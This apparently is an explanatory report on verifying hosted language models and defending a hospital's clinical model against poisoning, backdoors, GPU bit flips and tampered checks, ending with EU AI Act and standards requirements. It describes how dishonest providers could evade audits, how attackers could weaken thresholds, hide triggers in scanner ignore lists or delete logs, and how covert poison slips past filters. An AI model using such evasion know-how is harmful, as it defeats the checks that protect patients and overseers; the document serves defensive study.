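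2. Measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token or character.
3. Calculate *S*_P + *S*_T − 2*S*_PT, where *S*_P is the average similarity between two of the provider's answers, *S*_T the average between two of the trusted copy's, and *S*_PT the average between one of each.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate. If the real result is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the models probably differ.

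Suppose two answers from the provider agree at 26% of positions on average, two from the trusted copy agree at 20%, and one from each agree at 19%. The result is 0.26 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.19 = 0.08. If both sets of answers came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

In simulations with a 5% false-positive rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models. It could also detect fine-tuning, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

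In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as if the provider had substituted another company's model. The test can't show why, but compression, a software error or an undisclosed setting may have caused the differences. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers state that they did not share the work with any provider before publishing it.

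### Honest providers that look dishonest

A difference from the trusted copy can also be legitimate. *AgentProv* (2026) found that a provider's own system prompt can make text-based tests falsely indicate that the provider has swapped the model. It proposes comparing which software tools the model calls in set situations. This method detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, still uses text but allows for different settings. The customer runs the trusted copy over each answer and calculates

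*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √Σ*σ*ₜ².

Here *s*ₜ measures how unlikely token *t* is under the trusted copy, and *H*ₜ and *σ*ₜ² are the expected mean and variance of that measure at that point. A higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random, which raises the scores of all the provider's answers. The method therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, and raises an alarm if there are more than the trusted copy produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

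On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false-positive rate was at most 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 plus a few minutes on a graphics card. The detection rate depended heavily on the substitute. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B with each provider's default settings:

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
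| Previous release, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows show the same substitute model on different platforms, so the way a provider runs a model can hide a substitution almost completely. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected a 10% substitution once it had to tolerate the same range of honest settings. The developers of the competing method made that comparison, but it fits the general problem that a test leaves more room for cheating when it accepts more variation as honest.

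*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also recognise unusual test queries and send them to the real model, while sending everything else to the cheap one. A hospital should therefore use prompts that look like its normal requests but describe invented patients, and spread them over time.

### Model makers test their hosts

Some developers now check the companies that host their open-weight models. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a program that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, published to do this. It sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares how the model uses software tools there and on Moonshot's own service. In 2025, some hosts' results were only 61% to 72% similar to Moonshot's.

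A low score can result from an honest mistake. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests without a formatting error, but the same model's tool calling was broken at first on vLLM. A customer could easily have mistaken Kimi K2 for a cheaper model.

Moonshot has since added tests of image input and very long answers. The long-answer tests can expose memory bugs and compression damage that short tests miss. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot also gives hosts early access so they can find faults before release, and plans a public leaderboard. The K2 verifier is better at finding mistakes than fraud, because its prompts are public and a dishonest host could handle them differently from other requests.

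### Recomputing individual answers

The audits above use many answers to assess a service. To check a particular answer, a customer with a trusted copy of the model could run the same request again, but the results often differ even when the service is running the right model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model given the same input 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different answers. Tiny rounding differences can change one token, which then changes the rest of the answer.

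Their method avoids this by checking one token at a time. A model gives each possible next token *i* a score *ℓ*ᵢ. Many systems then add random noise *g*ᵢ, scaled by the temperature *T*, and choose the token with the highest total, *ℓ*ᵢ + *Tg*ᵢ. The noise comes from a random seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce it. The verifier feeds the provider's whole answer into the trusted copy and, at each position, subtracts the chosen token's total from the highest total.

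If the provider chose "Tuesday" with a total of 8.30 and the verifier's highest total is 8.31 for "Monday", the gap of 0.01 is probably a rounding difference. If the total for "Tuesday" is only 5.1, the provider probably ran a different computation. In tests, more than 98% of the tokens from honest providers matched the verifier's top choice.

Averaged over 300 tokens, the gaps distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly (ROC-AUC above 0.999), so a single discharge note of that length would be enough. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect and would show up only across several notes. The method worked least well when it had to allow for different kinds of graphics card. For one model, it then could not reliably detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 at a 1% false-positive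 rate.

The provider does no extra computation, and the verifier can process a finished answer faster than the model wrote it. Checking a random sample of answers keeps the verifier's computation low.

A second version needs even less text. The provider sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations along with its answer, and the verifier compares it with its own. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression. The fingerprints added less than half a byte per token when both sides used the same hardware, but up to 30 bytes in the hardest mismatched case. They show only that the right model processed the text, so a provider could generate the text another way and compute the fingerprints afterwards.

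Both versions need the model's weights, so customers can't use them on closed models. The first also needs the provider to share its random seeds. A customer can avoid needing the seeds by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the noise, but a dishonest provider could then use the real model only for temperature-zero requests.

Zero-knowledge proofs would let a provider keep its weights secret, but they are far slower. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At one step per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

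None of these methods detects a backdoor that was already in the promised model, because the trusted copy would have the same backdoor and give the same bad answer.

### Bits that flip in memory

A server can load the correct model and still end up with a different one in memory. Radiation or a worn-out chip can flip a bit by accident, and an attacker can flip one deliberately with Rowhammer, which reads some rows of memory so rapidly that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge. Attesting the software that a machine loaded would not reveal this, because the change happens after loading.

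Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that the attack works on a graphics card. They flipped eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, and a single flip reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.5%. The damage depends heavily on which bit is flipped. In the 16-bit format they attacked, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Flips in the less important part of the number changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

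The attacker had to run a program on the same card as the victim, with error correction switched off. A model damaged this badly would also fail its next test on known cases. But the researchers cite other work in which bit flips planted backdoors, and those would be much harder to notice.

Error-correcting memory, which NVIDIA recommended, stopped the 2025 attack. It stores extra bits that let the card repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. On the A6000, it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory.

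*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that error correction is not enough. Its attack caused thousands of times as many bit flips as GPUHammer on four NVIDIA workstation cards, sometimes with two or three in the same block. With error correction on, an A6000 had about one error an hour that it could detect but not repair, and each one forced a reset of the card. Three flips in a block can make the card "correct" the data to a wrong value without warning. The researchers also used such errors to gain full control of the host computer.

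The researchers demonstrated this takeover with error correction on for only one of the four cards, the A6000, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let them turn error correction on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nevertheless reports that the takeover works on all four with error correction on. The researchers found no bit flips on the cards they tested that have high-bandwidth memory, the type in the server cards that run most large models, but a better attack might still work on those cards.

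Administrators can watch how many errors the card corrects and how often it replaces a faulty row of memory, because a sudden rise in either may reveal an attack. But Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and the card replaces a row only after an error that it detects but can't repair, so silent errors don't trigger a replacement. The researchers recommend stronger error correction and memory that refreshes the rows next to heavily used ones.

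The hospital can also hash the weights in memory at regular intervals and reload the model from its signed file if the hash has changed. At the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured for files, hashing 30 gigabytes once a minute would take less than 2% of each minute, not counting the time to copy the weights off the graphics card. A flipped bit could still affect answers for up to a minute. An attacker who controls the host computer could make the check report the old hash, so a separate machine should also test the service with known cases.

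## Combining the checks, and what guidance and law require

Hashing the weights in memory can reveal a flipped bit, but it won't detect that a model was already poisoned when the hospital loaded it. Covering every stage from patient record to running service takes several checks. The hospital has to decide what order to run them in, who acts on the results, and what to do when one fails.

### Seven steps to a release

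Suppose the hospital is preparing version 6 of its discharge-note model. It could work through these steps:

| Step | What the hospital tests | What stops the release | Who decides | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Base model | Signature, hashes and file formats | A missing or wrong signature, a changed file, or unexpected code | Automatic | Manifest, signature and hashes |
| 2. Dataset | Rules, earlier batches, labels, and a random sample read by hand | A serious rule failure, or too many errors in the sample | Data manager and a doctor | Signed dataset, rejected records and reasons |
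| 3. Poisoning | Each record's effect on a model | An unexplained pattern among the flagged records | Security officer and a doctor | All scores and decisions |
| 4. Training | An exact rerun on a second machine | A different final hash | An engineer who did not run the training | Code, settings, random seeds and checkpoints |
| 5. Accuracy | 2,000 held-out cases | A low score overall or for one group, or a clear drop from version 5 | A senior doctor | Every draft and score, and the test set's hash |
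| 6. Hidden triggers | Weights and activations | A phrase that reliably changes the drafts | Security officer | Candidate phrases, prompts and outputs |
| 7. Loading | Hashes on the server, and known cases sent through the live service | A wrong hash or a drop in the score | Automatic | Server logs |

The hospital should sign the weights as soon as step 4 ends. If the hospital compresses them to fit its graphics cards, it should do so before step 5 and sign the compressed version too, so that the doctors approve the same file that will be used to write patients' notes.

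Step 3 can't block a release every time the filter flags a record, because a filter with an average false-positive rate of 2.8%, like the gradient filter described earlier, would flag about 140 of 5,000 clean records. Reviewers therefore look for something the flagged records share, such as an odd code or the account that entered them.

Each step also delays some good models. If each of the seven steps wrongly stopped 5% of good releases, independently of the others, about 30% of them would be stopped at least once (1 − 0.95⁷). Staff who see so many false alarms may start ignoring them. Anyone who overrides an alarm should therefore have to sign a written reason, and nobody should approve a model they trained.

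### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three checks each miss 20% of attacks. If their failures are independent, an attack evades all three with a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the same attacks evade all three, the figure is still 20%, and the second and third checks have added nothing. In general, the probability is

P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) × P(*C* | *A* and *B*),

where *A*, *B* and *C* stand for a miss by each check. The last factor is the share of attacks the third check misses among those that have already evaded the other two. A developer who reports only the check's overall detection rate hasn't measured this.

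For a case in between, suppose one attack in ten can evade every check. Each check also misses one in nine of the remaining attacks, so it misses 20% of all attacks. About 10.1% of attacks get past all three checks, and a fourth check of the same quality would reduce this only to 10.01%.

The hospital can test for shared weaknesses by planting attacks in copies of its own data and models. If it plants 100 and the checks fail independently, about one should evade all three. If eight do, the checks probably share a weakness. If none does, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. The result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

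### Checks with the same blind spot

Hashes, signatures, attestation and training reruns all compare something with an approved original, so they are likely to miss the same tampering. If the approved data was already poisoned, all four checks pass.

Accuracy tests, metamorphic tests and known cases sent through the live service all use inputs that the testers chose, so they all miss a trigger that is absent from those inputs. Data rules, label checks and many poisoning filters look for unusual records, so an attacker can evade them all at once by making the poison look ordinary. The covert poison in *Phantom Transfer* got past several filters with different designs.

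The 60 poisoned records from the earlier examples would probably pass steps 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7. Only the poisoning filter and the trigger scan have a good chance of exposing them. If each missed half of such attacks independently, a quarter would get through all seven steps. The true figure could be higher, because both checks may depend on the trigger strongly affecting the weights and so miss the same attacks.

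An additional check is most useful if it relies on different evidence from the other checks. For example, if a doctor works out the right follow-up for a sample of patients without seeing the drafts, the doctor's answers don't depend on the training data, the weights or the old test cases.

### Tampering with the checks

An attacker who can't get a model past the checks may try to change the checks. Lowering the required accuracy from 92% to 85% would let a much worse model through. Raising the poisoning filter's cutoff would keep suspicious records off the reviewers' list. Adding the secret code to a list of strings that the scanner ignores would hide the trigger. The attacker could also edit the answer key or delete the log entries that record the change.

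The hospital should protect thresholds, test cases, exception lists and checking programs as carefully as the model's weights. It can digitally sign them and require two people to approve any change. The people who train the model shouldn't be able to alter the checks. Logs should go straight to a separate machine where nobody can edit them, and a missing result should count as a failure.

Signatures won't reveal a check that has stopped working. Each run should therefore include items known to be bad, such as a weights file with one flipped bit, a batch with glucose in the wrong unit, and a small model with a known backdoor. If any of them passes, the hospital has to repair the check before releasing anything. It should also vary these items, because an attacker who knew them could alter a check to reject only those.

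### From alarm to retraining

Suppose the scan of version 6 in step 6 produces ten suspicious phrases, one of which is part of the attacker's code. The security officer adds this phrase to 20 test letters. The follow-up appointment disappears from ten drafts, and no missing appointment reappears. If the phrase had no effect, ten changes in the same direction would occur by chance about once in 500 tests. With ten phrases to test, the chance of at least one such false lead is about 2%, so the officer repeats the test on 40 new letters and gets the same result.

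Version 5, which has been in service for three weeks, also reacts to the code. The hospital takes it out of service and blocks version 6. It moves both models, with their datasets and logs, to read-only storage for investigators.

Going back one version isn't necessarily safe, since version 5 had also passed every step. The hospital chooses version 4 because its dataset was complete before the code first appeared in the records, and because the model doesn't react to the code. The server normally refuses old versions so that an attacker can't restore a faulty one. Two people have to authorise any exception. If the hospital had no version it could trust, doctors would have to write the notes themselves.

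Meanwhile, some patients may have missed appointments. At 400 discharges a week, version 5 drafted about 1,200 notes. Staff search the referral letters for the code and find it in nine. Doctors recheck those patients first, then a random sample of the others, because the model may have a second trigger.

The dataset's history shows that all 60 poisoned records came from one account, along with 140 other records. The account's owner may be the attacker, or someone may have stolen the owner's password. The hospital suspends the account, compares all 200 records with the original charts, and finds out how the false entries got in. If it doesn't close that route, the next export could contain more false entries.

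The hospital then removes all 200 records, retrains from the verified base model and repeats every step. It adds 300 letters containing the code, or variations of it, to the tests. If the code changes none of the drafts, the hospital can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1% of similar letters. If the code still changes the new model's drafts, the search may have missed some poisoned records, or the problem may lie in the base model or the training code.

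### The 2025 joint guidance

The NSA published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers much of this process and deals with three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. It is advice and creates no legal duties.

The agencies recommend recording the data's history in a signed, append-only ledger. Anyone who changes a record signs the new version, and the old one remains. Developers should check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database.

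At the hospital, this would expose an intruder who edited records directly in storage. It wouldn't stop an employee from entering false records in the normal way, although it would show whose account signed them. An append-only ledger can conflict with rules on deleting patient data. The guidance allows for developers needing to delete old material. The hospital could perhaps delete a record's content but keep its hash and signature.

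The guidance is much less specific about removing poison from web-scale data. It calls such filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and says that prescribing precise methods is impractical for now. It suggests looking for agreement between sources, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the developer would lose accurate material that appears only once.

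The agencies also want buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's data and models are free from known compromised data. This is a weak assurance because it covers only what is known. A supplier could sign truthfully if its filter missed 250 poisoned documents in a billion, or if it never looked. A careful supplier is more likely to find something it has to declare. Elsewhere, the agencies make the better suggestion that developers describe their filtering methods and provide test results. A buyer could then ask which attacks the supplier tested and how many poisoned examples the filter missed. A certificate may still be worth having, because it makes the supplier answerable for a false statement.

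The later evidence fits poorly with the advice to "outnumber" poisoned examples with clean ones. The guidance limits this advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but a few can be enough for an attack to succeed. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, making the dataset a hundred times larger raised the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five.

The guidance suggests creating slight variations of existing examples as one way to get more data, but this could even make things worse. If the hospital added nine variations of every record before finding the poison, it would have 600 poisoned records instead of 60. Their share of the dataset would still be 1.2%, but their number seems to matter more.

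Clean data can weaken attacks that depend on the share of poisoned examples in the training data, such as the one in *Phantom Transfer*. According to the guidance, outnumbering poisoned examples with clean ones works only during training, not on a finished model, but further training on clean examples nearly removed one of the GPT-3.5 backdoors.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act are binding law, but they cover only high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because of its use in a listed area such as education, employment or law enforcement.

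A program that only tidies up a doctor's text may not be a medical device, but one that recommends follow-up care could well be. EU device law applies most clearly when a supplier sells such a program to hospitals, since the law has some exemptions for devices that hospitals make for their own use.

Article 10 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or market it under their own name, to manage the origin, labelling and cleaning of their data, and any gaps in it. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The summary above the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 10* says the data must be free of errors, without that qualification, but it is not legally binding. Article 10 sets no maximum error rate and doesn't mention poisoning.

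Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's lifecycle. It names data poisoning and model poisoning among the attacks that providers must address with technical measures where appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that robustness here concerns accidental faults, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks. The hospital's change of glucose units would therefore be a robustness problem, and the 60 planted records a cybersecurity problem.

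The duty seems slightly stricter for accidents than for attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults, but only "resilient" to attacks by unauthorised third parties. Nolte and colleagues suggest this is because providers have less control over attackers. It is also not entirely clear whether "unauthorised third parties" includes an employee who plants false records through a legitimate account.

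Article 15 sets goals but doesn't specify how many poisoned records a system must withstand, what detection rate is enough, or how to measure consistent performance. Providers choose their own accuracy measure, and as Nolte and colleagues point out, a model can look more robust under one measure than another. Nolte and colleagues also read Article 15 as requiring a separate assessment of each component. On that reading, a provider would still have to examine the training data and the base model even if the finished system had a good accuracy score.

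### When the duties apply

In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for medical devices and other regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to difficulties with technical standards.

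The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves Article 15 itself unchanged. Systems in use before the new dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, high-risk systems meant for public authorities, which could include some used in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Commission may also limit the duties where product law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, although Orrick gives the year as 2028. Providers of products that meet certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, will automatically satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. That Act excludes medical devices, so their makers don't benefit from this.

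A company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information, technical access and other help it will give. The 2026 changes added fines for breaking this rule. The exemption for free and open-source components doesn't extend to general-purpose models, so it wouldn't cover the publisher of an open-weight language model. The rule doesn't require a certificate that the training data is clean.

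Even before these dates, the General Data Protection Regulation requires hospitals in the EU to protect patients' personal data with technical and organisational security measures, but it does not prescribe a test for poisoned models.

### Standards that could supply the tests

Standards are meant to turn such general goals into specific procedures. They are usually voluntary, and many AI security standards still leave users to set the limits.

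In the United States, NIST's 2025 report on attacks against machine learning classifies kinds of poisoning and possible defences, but sets no pass mark for tests. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. Its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is mandatory for most federal information systems, but a private hospital can choose whether to follow it.

In Europe, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Developers can use the standard now, but it isn't meant for systems that academics build only for research. National standards organisations formally approved it, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*.

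The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the AI Act, the Commission reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission lists the standard in the Official Journal, and authorities then presume that providers who follow it comply with the requirements it covers. Providers can choose another method, but they have to show that it is good enough.

The first standard of this kind, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard will help providers meet Article 17, which requires a quality management system. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. A quality management system could specify who may override a failed check, but it doesn't establish that the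 check can find a backdoor.

A second standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), was still a draft in May 2026. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting and responding to data poisoning and model poisoning, and it covers tests of resistance to poisoning and the criteria for passing them. Its definition of data poisoning includes material that a model retrieves while answering, such as false web pages.

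Following the draft does not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique isn't reasonably available for a system, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible because no current scanner works on every kind of model, but it could also let a provider justify a weak test. The clauses on poisoning tests and pass criteria are each under a page long, so they probably leave most numerical limits to the provider.

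CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets the organisations skip the final vote on an AI standard if the consultation on its draft is positive. They can leave comments to be dealt with in the next version, so they could publish a standard with weaknesses that reviewers have already reported.

In May 2026, CEN-CENELEC sent its members a draft cybersecurity standard for consultation. A provider that follows a draft is not presumed to comply with Article 15, because the Commission reviews and lists only published standards.
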